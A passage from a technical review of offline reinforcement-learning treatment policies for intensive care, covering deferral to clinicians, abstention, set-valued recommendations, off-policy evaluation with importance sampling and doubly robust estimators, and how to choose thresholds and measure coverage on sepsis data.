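Suppose that, averaged over the sampled models, the clinician's decision adds 2 percentage points of survival, with a standard deviation of 5 points between models. If the penalty for deferring is 0.5 points, the clinician's advantage exceeds it in about 62 of 100 models. The policy therefore defers if the required share of models, τ, is 0.5, but makes a recommendation if τ is 0.7. A larger penalty would also make the policy less likely to defer.

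| Cost *c* | Models favoring the clinician | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 66 of 100 | defer | defer | recommend |
| 0.5 points | 62 of 100 | defer | defer | recommend |
| 3 points | 42 of 100 | defer | recommend | recommend |

Joshi and colleagues suggest a smaller penalty for deferring to the clinician in critical care than in chronic care. The penalty could reasonably be close to zero in an intensive-care unit, where a clinician is at the bedside anyway.

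The vote doesn't account for how much each side wins by. Suppose 62 models favor the policy by 1 point and 38 favor the clinician by 20 points. The clinician is ahead by about 7 points on average, but a threshold of 0.5 leaves the decision to the policy. A low threshold is safer for a treatment that might be very harmful.

### Tests on simulated and HIV patients

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the artificial problem, a diabetes simulator and two problems built from HIV records. None of the tests used intensive-care data. The values are on a different scale in each row and exclude the penalty for deferral.

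| Test | Fixed policy alone | "Clinician" alone | With deferral | Decisions deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

The combination can beat both of its parts because each is better in different states. But the "clinician" was a modeled policy in every test. In the diabetes simulator, each patient's physiology drifts over 24 hours towards another patient's. The fixed policy had learned from patients whose physiology did not change. The "clinician" was a reinforcement-learning policy trained on the changing patients, with some random choices mixed in. The test shows that the method can detect an outdated policy. It gives less evidence about whether the method can tell when a real doctor would beat a reasonably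 good policy.

Looking ahead also added little in the diabetes test. A version that used only immediate rewards reached 36.8 and deferred 41% of the time. With one sampled model instead of 200, the policy reached 36.7 and deferred only 30% of the time.

The HIV tests drew on 32,960 patients and 25 drug combinations. In the first case, the fixed policy represented first-line therapy and the "clinician" represented second-line therapy, which doctors switch to when the virus becomes resistant. The method's value was 14.8 ± 0.3 and the "clinician's" was 14.1 ± 0.6. This gain is within the margin of error, so it is fairer to say that the method matched second-line therapy while leaving two thirds of the decisions to the fixed policy. The gain was clearer in the second case, which concerned a different viral subtype. The number of sampled models mattered a great deal in these tests. With a single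 model, the value in the first case fell to 9.3, although the method deferred more often.

Nobody knows how HIV would have progressed under treatments that patients did not receive, so Joshi and colleagues scored the HIV policies in a model fitted to data. If the records cause errors in such a model, they can cause the same errors in the deferral rule, and the score won't show them.

The paper also compares 11 costs and six thresholds and reports the best combination for each test. The best threshold was always 0.2 or 0.4. The method did best when it deferred even though most of the sampled models did not predict better results under the clinician.

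### Where the records are empty

The sampled models differed little in the two simulations. Joshi and colleagues report that model uncertainty, which more data would reduce, made up about 1% of the total uncertainty for one example patient in each simulation. These tests therefore can't show what the rule does for a patient unlike any in the records.

The answer depends on the prior, the set of assumptions the method starts with before using any data. For a problem with a fixed list of states, the prior works like a handful of imaginary patients added to the counts. They barely affect the estimate for a treatment that 400 real patients received, but they entirely determine it for a treatment that nobody received.

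If the records for a state include neither the policy's treatment nor the clinician's, the estimates for both treatments rest on the same imaginary patients. The clinician then does better in about half of the sampled models, or fewer once the penalty for deferring is subtracted. With a threshold of 0.7, the policy therefore chooses the treatment for these patients, even though no recorded patient in their state received either option.

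The more worrying case is when the policy recommends a treatment nobody has tried, while clinicians have given their usual one hundreds of times. Suppose a sepsis problem has 750 states and a prior of one imaginary patient for each possible next state. Survival averages 80% across the states, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The untried treatment then has an expected survival of 80% in every state, however sick the patient is. That estimate also barely varies between the sampled models, with a standard deviation of only 20 / √751, or about 0.7 points. Before any cost is applied, the vote is as follows.

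| Survival with the clinicians' usual treatment | Models favoring the clinician | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | nearly all | defer |
| 80% | about half | depends on τ |
| 60% | almost none | recommend the untried treatment |

The rule would recommend an untried treatment to the sicker patients and appear certain about it. Lowering τ does not help, because the clinician does better in almost none of the sampled models. A weaker prior, with one imaginary patient divided among all 750 states, would widen the spread to about 14 points, but the untried treatment would still do better in most models for the patients in the last row. Requiring a minimum number of real cases would prevent this recommendation, as would a prior that assumes bad outcomes for untried treatments.

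In *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020) describe a method that keeps the clinicians' most common treatment unless the probability that the alternative is no better falls below α, which they set at 1%, 5% or 10%. If the sampled models split evenly on which treatment is better, the method keeps the clinicians' treatment.

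With a cost of zero, this test is the same as the one in Sequential Learning-to-Defer apart from ties, although it looks like the opposite. Sequential Learning-to-Defer with τ = 0.05 defers wherever this test with α = 0.05 keeps the clinicians' treatment. In practice, the two differ because people who think of the number as a significance level choose 0.05, while people who tune it for the best score may end up at 0.4. Sonabend-W and colleagues expect rare treatments to fail their test because the estimates for them vary widely. That protection also depends on the prior, and the narrow prior in the sepsis example would remove it.

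Sonabend-W and colleagues tested their method on sepsis, using 12,991 patients from MIMIC-III, ten four-hour steps per patient, 1,000 states and the usual 25 actions. The reward measured organ failure instead of survival. The learned policy hardly ever departed from what clinicians did, and policies that departed more freely had lower estimated values. They conclude that these data don't allow an improvement on the clinicians.

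They also show the estimates for one rarely visited state, where the values of several treatments overlap almost completely. They suggest that a physician could conclude that all the treatments lead to similar results and pick the one with the fewest side effects. But this state has few cases, so the estimates are imprecise and may overlap even if the treatments' results differ.

A sepsis version of Sequential Learning-to-Defer trained on this data set would depend heavily on its prior. The training set holds about 104,000 decisions, or roughly four for each pair of state and action. Because the method fits a separate model for each time step, each model would have about 0.4 decisions per pair.

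### What the clinician sees and the records omit

Both methods represent the clinician by the treatments recorded in each state. A real clinician may do better than this stand-in, because clinicians also act on unrecorded information.

Suppose half of the patients in a state have a sign that is visible at the bedside but missing from the records. Of patients with the sign, 90% survive if they get a drug and 60% if they don't. Of patients without it, 60% survive with the drug and 90% without. Clinicians who notice the sign give the drug only to patients who have it, so the records show 90% survival both with and without the drug. A policy that gives everyone the drug therefore appears to match the clinicians, but only 75% of its patients would survive. The sampled models can't reveal this difference, and any penalty for deferring makes the rule less likely to defer.

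*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes a deferral method for this situation, limited to a single decision. The method allows the true probabilities of treatment to lie anywhere within a range around the estimated ones. It then learns which patients to leave to people, who may know things that are missing from the records.

### A reward for abstaining

*Policy Learning with Abstention* does not model the clinician. When its policy abstains from choosing between two treatments, the abstention is scored as the average of their results, as if a coin toss had decided, plus a fixed bonus *p*.

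If survival is 84% with one treatment and 80% with the other, the average is 82%. With a bonus of 1 point, abstaining scores 83, so the policy recommends the better treatment. With a bonus of 3 points, abstaining scores 85, so the policy abstains. In general, the policy abstains if the two survival rates differ by less than twice the bonus.

The bonus amounts to an assumption about the clinician's skill. A clinician who picks the better of two treatments with probability *q* does better than a coin flip, on average, by (*q* − 0.5) times *d*, the difference between the treatments in points. A bonus of 1 point therefore assumes that *q* is 0.5 + 1/*d*.

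| Difference between the treatments | Share of correct choices by the clinician |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 100% |
| 4 points | 75% |
| 10 points | 60% |

This is the wrong way round, since clinicians presumably find it easier to spot a large difference than a small one.

The bonus does buy a strong guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy falls short of the best policy that always recommends by at most a constant times

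(*d* × ln(*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / (*p* × *n* × κ²).

Here *n* is the number of patients, *d* measures how complicated the permitted policies are, and κ (kappa) is the smallest probability with which any patient could have received either treatment. Quadrupling the number of patients cuts the permitted loss to about a quarter, whereas ordinary guarantees of this type only halve it. Abstention makes this faster rate possible because the policy no longer has to choose correctly in close cases.

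However, the guarantee assumes that patients receive the bonus. If clinicians add less than *p* to the coin toss, the true loss may exceed the limit. Without any bonus, the guarantee returns to the slower rate.

The theorem also assumes that every kind of patient had a fair chance of receiving each treatment. With 20,000 patients, *d* = 10, a bonus of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, a 5% chance of failure and the unstated constant set to 1, the permitted loss is 0.8 in a trial that assigned treatment by coin toss (κ = 0.5). If some patients had only a 10% chance of one treatment, the permitted loss rises to about 20, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 1. The theorem does not apply to patients who never received one of the treatments.

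The bonus can be chosen to limit the harm if outcomes at the new hospital differ from those in the records. If they may differ by up to 4 points on average, a bonus of 2 points gives the best worst-case result, provided that a coin toss decides the treatment whenever the policy abstains.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* also describes a procedure that compares the policy with current practice. It learns a policy for each of several sizes of abstention bonus and uses the existing treatment rule wherever a policy abstains. It then tests the combined policies on separate patients, starting with the smallest bonus, and adopts the first one that is significantly better than the existing rule. In simulations, the procedure adopted a worse policy at most 5% of the time. It found improvements more often than the alternatives with 1,000 or more patients, but a simpler method without abstention did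 better with 500 or fewer.

This is the most direct comparison described so far, because it uses outcomes under the existing rule instead of a model of the clinician. But it evaluates the policy as a whole, so a policy that helps 95% of patients and harms the rest can still pass.

### When the interval for an effect contains zero

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for single treatment decisions. The policy abstains when clinicians almost always give similar patients the same treatment, because the records then can't show what the other treatment would do. It also abstains when the interval for the treatment's effect on the patient contains zero. For example, it defers to the clinician if the drug might change survival by anything from −2 to +6 points, but recommends the drug if the interval runs from +1 to +5.

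Unlike a standard confidence interval, this interval can also account for hidden reasons behind the clinicians' choices. The user states how strongly such reasons might have affected who got the treatment, and the stronger the stated influence, the wider the interval. In the example of the unrecorded sign, the estimated effect is zero, so the policy would correctly defer. If the records had shown 92% against 90% by chance in a very large sample, only this widening would keep zero inside the interval.

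Gutman and colleagues applied the framework to patients in hospital with acute heart failure whose kidneys began to fail. Doctors must decide whether to reduce the dose of diuretics, which drain excess fluid, or to maintain or raise it. The policy could make a recommendation only when the probability of treatment was between 0.21 and 0.90, as it was in 461 of the 530 hospital stays in the test set. It deferred the other stays to the clinician, and the interval rule then deferred 139 more. The paper gives the starting number for this second step as 481 instead of 461, so the policy deferred between 35% and 39% of stays in total.

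That share depends on a lenient interval. The interval allowed hidden reasons to shift the odds of treatment by a factor of only about 1.1, and it ignored sampling error by using a point estimate. The training set had just 1,305 stays, so an ordinary 95% interval would probably have led to many more deferrals.

The main results come from policies that deferred only when the probability of treatment was extreme. Under the two best, kidney function recovered an estimated 41% and 46% of the way to its earlier level, compared with 22% under the doctors' decisions. Reducing everyone's dose gave an estimated recovery of 38%, which was not significantly worse than either policy. On readmissions for heart failure, the 41% policy did better than the doctors. Reducing everyone's dose did worse than the doctors and about as well as the 46% policy.

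The interval rule compares the two treatments with each other but does not account for how well the clinician chooses between them. It defers on an interval from −1 to +9 even if clinicians pick the worse treatment half of the time. Gutman and colleagues acknowledge that deferring on uncertainty alone may not give the best combined result, and suggest modeling the deferral decision directly. The rule also treats an interval from −0.5 to +0.5, where the choice hardly matters, the same as one from −20 to +20, where either treatment could be much better.

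### From one decision to a whole stay

Applying these one-decision rules every four hours would not be enough for sepsis, because the effect of a vasopressor depends on later decisions. An interval for that effect has to assume how the policy and the clinician will divide the decisions for the rest of the stay. Sequential Learning-to-Defer provides a way to do this by working backwards from the last decision.

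The amount of data needed grows much faster than the number of decisions. If clinicians chose between two treatments by coin toss at each of 18 decisions, only one patient in 262,144 would follow any given sequence. Treating the whole sequence as one choice would raise the factor 1/κ² in the guarantee from 4 to about 69 billion. Gutman and colleagues name this shrinking overlap between patients' courses as a main obstacle. Researchers could reduce the problem by assuming that the current state contains everything relevant about the past, but that assumption is doubtful for hospital records.

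The allowance for hidden reasons would grow too. If the same hidden reason acts at all 18 decisions, a factor of 1.1 per decision multiplies to about 6. The bonus for abstaining would also add up. A policy that earned 2 points per abstention could collect 36 over a stay by never recommending anything, so the bonus would have to apply once per patient or shrink with the number of decisions. *Policy Learning with Abstention* would also need to handle the 25 treatments in the usual sepsis grid instead of two.

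The alternative is to narrow the question. Gutman and colleagues recommend such systems only for a single decision at a well-defined time, with few options and no clear guideline. One example might be whether to start a vasopressor after the first 30 mL/kg of fluid, but a policy for that choice would leave nearly all the later decisions of the stay to the clinician.

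## How can such a policy be evaluated and its threshold chosen from past records?

Researchers have to judge a set-valued or abstaining policy from the records of patients whose clinicians never saw its output. Patients who received a treatment it would have recommended may differ from the rest, so most off-policy evaluation methods reweight them.

### Reweighting the patients who match

Suppose a policy recommends a high dose for everyone, and the records contain 200 patients.

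| Patients | Low dose | High dose | Survivors with high dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 80 | 20 | 18 |
| Severely ill | 20 | 80 | 56 |

Of the 100 patients who got the high dose, 74 survived. But 80% of them were severely ill, compared with half of all patients, so 74% is too low an estimate for the policy. Importance sampling corrects this by giving each patient the weight

probability of the treatment under the policy / probability of the treatment under the clinicians.

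The weight is 1 / 0.2 = 5 for a mildly ill patient on the high dose, 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 for a severely ill one, and 0 for everyone on the low dose. The estimate is (5 × 18 + 1.25 × 56) / 200 = 80%, which is the average of the 90% and 70% survival rates in the two groups.

The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 200² / 625 = 64, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 64 equally weighted patients.

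Researchers usually have to estimate the clinicians' probabilities, and small errors can noticeably change the result. If they estimate the chance of a high dose for mildly ill patients at 25% when it is really 20%, the weight falls from 5 to 4 and the estimate from 80% to 71%. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which gives 79% with the same incorrect weight. As *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains, this method makes the estimate less variable but introduces some bias.

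A doubly robust estimator also uses a model that predicts outcomes. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the formula for a single decision:

predicted outcome under the policy + weight × (actual outcome − predicted outcome).

Suppose the model predicts 94% survival for mildly ill patients on the high dose and 70% for severely ill ones, an average of 82%. That implies 18.8 survivors among the 20 mildly ill patients, but only 18 survived. With a weight of 5, the correction is 5 × (−0.8) / 200, or −2 percentage points, so the estimate is again 80%. With the wrong weight of 4, the estimate is 80.4%, which is much closer to 80% than the 71% from importance sampling alone. The method gives the right answer on average if either the model or the weights are right, but it can be wrong if both are wrong.

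### From one decision to a whole stay

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) extended the estimator to sequences of decisions. A patient's weight is then the product of the factors for all the decisions. If the policy always names one treatment, the weight is zero if the patient received a different treatment at even one decision.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found that on average only 25 of 3,855 sepsis patients in the test set had been treated as a learned policy recommended throughout. These patients stayed for 3.7 four-hour blocks, against 13 for the whole group, so an estimate based on them mostly described people who died or left within about 15 hours. Even a policy that always gave the clinicians' most common treatment matched only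 167 patients.

With such small groups, one weighted estimator rated never giving fluids or vasopressors above every other policy, because it counted only patients who had not needed treatment. A doubly robust estimator rated the learned policy above the clinicians, but that advantage disappeared in the version without a model. The model had valued the learned policy at about 70, although saving every patient after a stay of average length would be worth only about 50. Part of this overestimate carried over into the doubly robust estimate.

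Published effective sample sizes are not always comparable. Gottesman and colleagues counted patients with a non-zero weight. Tang and colleagues reported far more, 2,801 "usable" patients out of 4,189, but their sepsis policies reserved 1% of the probability for treatments outside the set. Suppose the set contains one treatment, the other 24 share that 1% equally, and all the treatments were equally common. A patient whose clinician disagreed with the policy once then has about 1/2,400 of the weight of a patient whose clinician always agreed, and so counts as usable but adds almost nothing to the estimate.

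The formula with squared weights accounts for this. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, used it and found an effective sample size of 93.6 among 44,894 patients. That is 0.21%, whereas a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. The largest weight was about 10¹⁵.

Researchers can cap the weights, but a doubly robust estimate with tightly capped weights relies mostly on its model. The stroke study capped them at 10 and compared the result with fitted-Q evaluation, which predicts a policy's value by repeated regression and uses no weights. The two estimates differed by 0.055, well above the study's limit of 0.02. With a reward adjusted for confounding, they differed by 0.007, which is within the limit. The closer agreement is a better sign, but both estimates depend on a model of the same records.

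Fitted-Q evaluation is not a safe replacement either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a test with known true values in which the method's ranking of policies was useless when the records came from a single past policy (correlations of −0.04 and −0.33 with the truth). Doubly robust estimates also became imprecise, because the effective sample size fell to about 1.5 out of 500, compared with about 57 for candidates that resembled one of several past policies. Hospitals whose doctors treat similar patients differently may therefore provide better data for evaluation than hospitals with uniform practice.

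### The value of a set depends on who chooses

Estimating the value of a set of treatments requires an assumption about how the clinician will choose from it. In the invented state from the first section, the policy might offer treatments A, B and C, with estimated survival of 0.84, 0.82 and 0.80. Clinicians had given them 400, 260 and 90 times among 756 decisions. The last column is calculated for 20,000 hypothetical patients who each face 18 independent decisions with the same frequencies.

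| The clinician picks | Survival | Effective sample size, 756 decisions | Effective sample size, 20,000 stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst option | 0.800 | 90 | none |
| At random | 0.820 | 516 | about 20 |
| As past clinicians did | 0.828 | 750 | about 17,300 |
| The best option | 0.840 | 400 | fewer than one |

A claim that every option on the list is acceptable requires the first row. The near-optimality margin is meant to ensure that this claim is true, but in this example the records contain the least evidence for it. Estimating the worst case also adds error. The option with the lowest estimate is often a rarely used treatment that did badly by chance, so the worst case tends to look worse than it is, which is safer than looking better than it is.

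The third row can be used to forecast what would happen if the same hospital introduced the list and doctors kept their habits. Its precision is misleading, because the estimate is precise only as a result of the list changing hardly anything. Clinicians already chose A, B or C in 99% of cases, and the estimate of 0.828 is practically the same as their current 0.829. The forecast would fail if doctors started to favor whichever treatment appeared first on the screen.

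Assuming that doctors choose at random is a reasonable convention for comparing two lists of options when nothing is known about who will use them. It should not be used as a forecast, because few doctors choose that way.

None of these assumptions can support the claim that a list works better than a single recommendation. The usual argument for lists is that doctors will use what they see at the bedside to pick the right option for each patient, in which case survival could exceed even the 0.84 in the last row. Past records don't show doctors choosing from such a list, so only a study with clinicians could test this.

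Gottesman and colleagues recommended offering several treatments partly because more patients' recorded treatments then match the policy. This helps only if the evaluation spreads the probability over the options, as in the second and third rows. A worst-case evaluation still follows only one treatment per state, so it loses this advantage.

### Why abstention steadies the estimate

Each abstention leaves a patient's weight unchanged, as in the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues. If clinicians choose the recommended action 30% of the time, a policy that makes 18 recommendations matches a patient's whole stay with probability 0.3¹⁸, or about one in 2.6 billion. A policy that abstains at 95% of steps makes about one recommendation per stay. The next table assumes 20,000 patients with 18 decisions each, and that recommendations occur independently.

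| Coverage | Stays that match | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | almost none | almost none |
| 50% | 0.04% | fewer than one |
| 20% | 6.6% | about 20 |
| 5% | 53% | about 2,700 |
| 1% | 88% | about 13,200 |

The share of matching stays overstates the strength of the evidence. At 20% coverage, more than 1,300 patients match, but a few with many matched recommendations have such large weights that the estimate is only as reliable as one from 20 patients.

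At 5% coverage, the policy is nearly the clinicians' own, so the estimate is much steadier, but the policy can improve on their decisions only slightly. If each recommendation raises survival by 1 percentage point when it changes what clinicians do, and they would have chosen the same treatment 30% of the time anyway, the average gain is 0.9 × 0.7 × 1, or about 0.6 points. At 85% survival, the standard error of that gain is also about 0.6 points. Even with 20,000 patients, the study would probably fail to detect a real benefit of six lives saved per thousand.

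Longer time steps reduce the number of decisions too. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, evaluated policies on the same patients with steps of one, two, four and eight hours. The largest effective sample size for one group of policies was about 80 with one-hour steps and over 350 with eight-hour steps. But eight hours is a long time in septic shock, and an abstaining policy can still react within the hour.

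A policy can also stay close to clinicians' practice without abstaining. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate clinicians' doses. The system draws several candidate doses from this model, and a separate value model picks one. The number of candidates works like a threshold, because drawing more lets the policy move further from clinicians' practice. On held-out patients, the policy's doubly robust value was 0.214 higher than the estimate for clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), and fewer weights needed capping than when the value model was not limited to these candidates. Pei and colleagues point out that a policy can resemble clinicians overall and still select some actions that have too few cases in the records.

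### Three ways to set the threshold

Clinicians and researchers can agree on a tolerated loss before anyone looks at the results. It helps to state that loss in deaths instead of as a percentage of value, because the number of deaths a percentage allows depends on the reward scale. With 85% survival under the best treatment, a 5% margin allows about 18 additional deaths per 1,000 patients on the ±100 scale and about 43 on the 0 to 1 scale. Tang and colleagues tried margins from 0 to 10% and presented 5% as an illustration, so later studies have no reason to treat it as a clinical standard.

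A margin set this way cannot be adjusted to make the policy look better, but the records may contain too little data to confirm that the policy stays within it. To show with 95% confidence that the loss in survival is below 1 percentage point, a study would need an effective sample size of about 3,450, even if the estimated loss were zero and the best attainable survival were known exactly.

To choose an abstaining policy's threshold, a hospital can start with the number of recommendations its staff have time to consider. A unit with 20 patients makes 120 four-hourly decisions a day. If the doctors agree to review six recommendations a day, coverage is 5%, and the threshold is the confidence score that only 5% of past decisions exceeded. Choosing it this way requires no outcome data. However, the six highest-scoring recommendations of the day may still be poor, so the policy also needs a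 minimum standard of evidence, even if it then makes no recommendations on some days.

The third approach is to try many thresholds and keep the one with the best estimated result on patients not used in training. Sun and Tang did this for sepsis policies trained with batch-constrained Q-learning, which ignores actions that clinicians were unlikely to choose. For each step size and type of policy, they trained 40 candidates by combining eight values for the minimum probability with five random starts.

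Estimated survival came close to 100% when the effective sample size was small and declined as it grew, so the highest estimate alone was a poor basis for choosing a policy. Sun and Tang required a minimum effective sample size, such as 145 for one type of policy with four-hour steps, and chose the candidate with the highest estimate among those that met it. They set these cutoffs by hand and acknowledge that this may have biased the results.

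Such a cutoff protects against estimates based on very few patients, but it also favors policies that rarely make recommendations. In the coverage table above, a minimum of 1,000 would rule out the policy that makes a recommendation at 20% of decisions, however good its advice, while the policy with 1% coverage would pass easily.

### Why the best result is too good

Suppose 40 thresholds all lead to 85% survival, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate will be about 4 points too high. The errors are actually correlated, because all the thresholds are evaluated on the same patients, so the exaggeration is smaller. Reporting the highest estimate as the policy's result would still overstate survival.

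Keeping a third group of patients for a single final test avoids this. Sun and Tang used 70% of their 18,377 intensive-care stays for training, 15% for choosing among candidate policies and 15% for the final test. On the patients used for choosing, the candidates with nearest-neighbor estimates of clinicians' behavior reached values above the clinicians' 94.09 at every step size. On the test patients, six of the 16 selected policies fell below 94.09 with the same estimator.

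The effective sample size could also fall sharply in the final test. It was below the cutoff for nine of the 16 policies that used a neural network to imitate clinicians. In the worst case, the cutoff was 70 and the effective sample size was 2.19. That policy had an estimated survival of 96.9%, one of the highest in the study.

*Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* describes a stricter rule for using a policy. Researchers learn the policy on one part of the data, calculate a lower confidence bound for its value on another, and compare this bound with the value of existing practice. They choose in advance how much risk of doing worse they will accept. If they test several thresholds, they must also correct for the number of tests or fix their order in advance, because one of many bounds may pass by chance. The bootstrap used to calculate the bound is also unreliable when a few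 patients account for most of the total weight.

Other choices, including the reward and the estimator, can also make a policy look better than it is. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data and found that the performance of learning methods varied significantly with the evaluation metric and the problem definition. Random policies sometimes did better than learned ones. A separate test set does not help if researchers choose the estimator after seeing the test results.

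It also does not reveal bias that is present in every part of the records. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2022), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied a check that is routine in medical statistics. If the weights are right, groups that received different treatments should have similar characteristics, such as blood pressure, after reweighting. In the usual sepsis problem with 25 actions, the variances of the compared groups had already diverged by the fourth of 18 steps. They conclude that either the studies are at high risk of bias or the check is too imprecise for such long sequences. Passing the check would not rule out bias, because researchers can compare only recorded characteristics.

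### Bounds for rarely used treatments

When clinicians rarely gave a treatment, the records contain very few cases to reweight. Alif and colleagues instead calculate the lowest and highest values a policy could have on the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, whose designers had to invent outcomes for actions that rarely or never appeared in the records.

The lower bound assumes that every unsupported action kills the patient. Death is the worst outcome, so this bound holds whatever those actions would actually do. The usual upper bound assumes that an unsupported action works as well as the average supported action in the same state. It holds only if taking an unsupported action and then following the policy is no better than that average. This is plausible where doctors avoid a treatment because it is harmful, but it fails if they overlook a good one.

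Without the assumption, the upper bound on survival is the lower bound plus the probability that the policy takes at least one unsupported action during the stay. Survival reaches this upper bound if the first such action always saves the patient. The table shows the bounds on survival for four policies, two of them trained with batch-constrained Q-learning.

| Policy | Chance of an unsupported action | Lower bound | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption |
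|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, unsupported actions banned | 0% | 80.34% | 80.34% | 80.34% |
| Learned, no ban | 13.3% | 70.50% | 80.15% | 83.82% |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 41.58% | 78.18% | 89.20% |
| Random | 98.9% | 0.84% | 78.01% | 99.73% |

Alif and colleagues certify that one policy beats another if its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound. If there is no hidden benefit, the learned policy with the ban beats the one without it, since 80.34 is more than 80.15. The lead is only 0.19 points, so a tiny hidden benefit could reverse it. Without the assumption of no hidden benefit, the comparison is undecided, and none of the 19 policies in this part of the study can be certified as better than the clinicians, or even better than choosing at random.

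In a larger analysis with 50 simulated data sets, Alif and colleagues could certify 72.9% of all comparisons under the assumption and 53.5% without it. Nearly all the comparisons certified without it were between policies that never take unsupported actions, so the invented outcomes could not affect them. When at least one policy does take such actions, the certified share was 46.3% under the assumption but only 6.6% without it. Allowing for a hidden benefit one tenth as large as the maximum possible reduced the 46.3% to 24.9%. Most published rankings of such policies on this benchmark may therefore depend on how the benchmark's designers filled the gaps.

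The certificates worked well when the effects of supported actions were known exactly. On a sepsis simulator, all 152,237 certified comparisons were correct, including 41,907 that relied on the assumption. But in artificial problems where rare actions had hidden benefits, 2,342 of the 3,459 certificates that relied on the assumption were wrong.

The bounds also assume that the estimated effects of supported actions are correct. Alif and colleagues added confidence limits that were valid for all these effects together, but with 2,000 to 10,000 simulated hospital stays, the intervals were too wide to certify any comparison. When the records omitted whether a patient had diabetes, which the simulated doctors knew, 43.7% of the ordinary certificates were wrong, compared with 7.5% when the records included it.

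The benchmark is also a problem for abstaining policies because clinicians often take actions that it counts as unsupported. A policy that leaves 95% of decisions to clinicians would therefore have bounds nearly as wide as theirs, from about 42% to 78% even without hidden benefit. The original records show how the clinicians' patients fared, including those given rare treatments, so researchers should evaluate such a policy on those records, where abstention makes the estimate more precise.

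The benchmark is also unsuitable for deciding whether to ban rarely used actions. Alif and colleagues prove that under either way of filling the gaps, the best policy that avoids unsupported actions is as good as the best policy overall. A ban therefore always appears harmless, even if a banned treatment would have saved lives.

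## How many recommendations are lost to abstention?

The measured loss from abstention depends on whether researchers count states, decisions, patients or whole stays, and published percentages don't all count the same thing. For example, a policy can make a recommendation at 90% of decisions and still abstain at least once during most patients' stays.

### Coverage by state, decision, patient and stay

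A hypothetical policy shows how far the measures can diverge. It makes recommendations in 40 of 100 states, but these are the common ones and account for 90% of decisions. Each patient has 18 decisions, each with an independent 90% chance of a recommendation.

| Coverage by | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State | States in which the policy makes a recommendation | 40% |
| Decision | Decisions with a recommendation | 90% |
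| Patient | Patients who get at least one recommendation | almost 100% |
| Whole stay | Stays with a recommendation at every decision | 15% |

The last figure is 0.9 to the power of 18, and it would be 73% for a stay with only three decisions. It also depends heavily on the assumption that abstentions are independent. The policy would cover 90% of stays from start to finish if all the abstentions fell on the same tenth of patients, but none if they were spread evenly, with one or two in every stay.

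Coverage by state shows how much of the policy there is to review, and coverage by decision shows how often hospital staff will see a recommendation. Whole-stay coverage matters because researchers may calculate Q-values by assuming that the policy will also make every later decision. Those Q-values describe only the stays in which the policy never abstains.

The number of patients who get any recommendation is hardest to guess when coverage is low. Sharma and colleagues' hypotension policy abstained more than 95% of the time, on records with about 58 steps per patient. At 5% coverage, about 95% of patients would get at least one recommendation if the recommendations were independent, but only about 5% would if they were all concentrated in the same few patients.

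### What a minimum count excludes in ICU-Sepsis

The ICU-Sepsis benchmark makes it possible to count exactly how many recommendations are lost to abstention. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) used the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III to build a fixed table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next. Researchers can use it to compare learning algorithms without access to patient data, but Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about treatment from it.

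Version 2 has 713 states, and only 12.6% of its state-action pairs meet the requirement of more than 20 cases. But these pairs are the common treatments, and they make up 87.9% of clinicians' decisions in the benchmark's model. Alif and colleagues report how often different policies choose pairs that don't meet the requirement. Three of the policies come from learning methods that are designed to stay close to the recorded treatments but don't ban unsupported actions outright.

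| Policy | Unsupported decisions | Stays with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| Clinicians | 12.1% | 47.6% |
| Random | 85.9% | 98.9% |

A policy limited to supported actions therefore excludes about an eighth of the actions clinicians take. Under the same limit, set-valued policies can rarely offer long lists, however wide the margin, because an average state has only about three supported actions.

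A policy that is banned from choosing unsupported actions still recommends one of the remaining treatments, so it never abstains. A designer could instead let the policy abstain whenever its preferred action lacks support. The policy from batch-constrained Q-learning would then make a recommendation at every decision in 86.7% of stays, and at about 96.6% of decisions overall. The figure for stays is exact within the benchmark, because nothing after the first abstention can change it. The figure for decisions is approximate, because the clinician's treatment after an abstention may lead the patient to different states.

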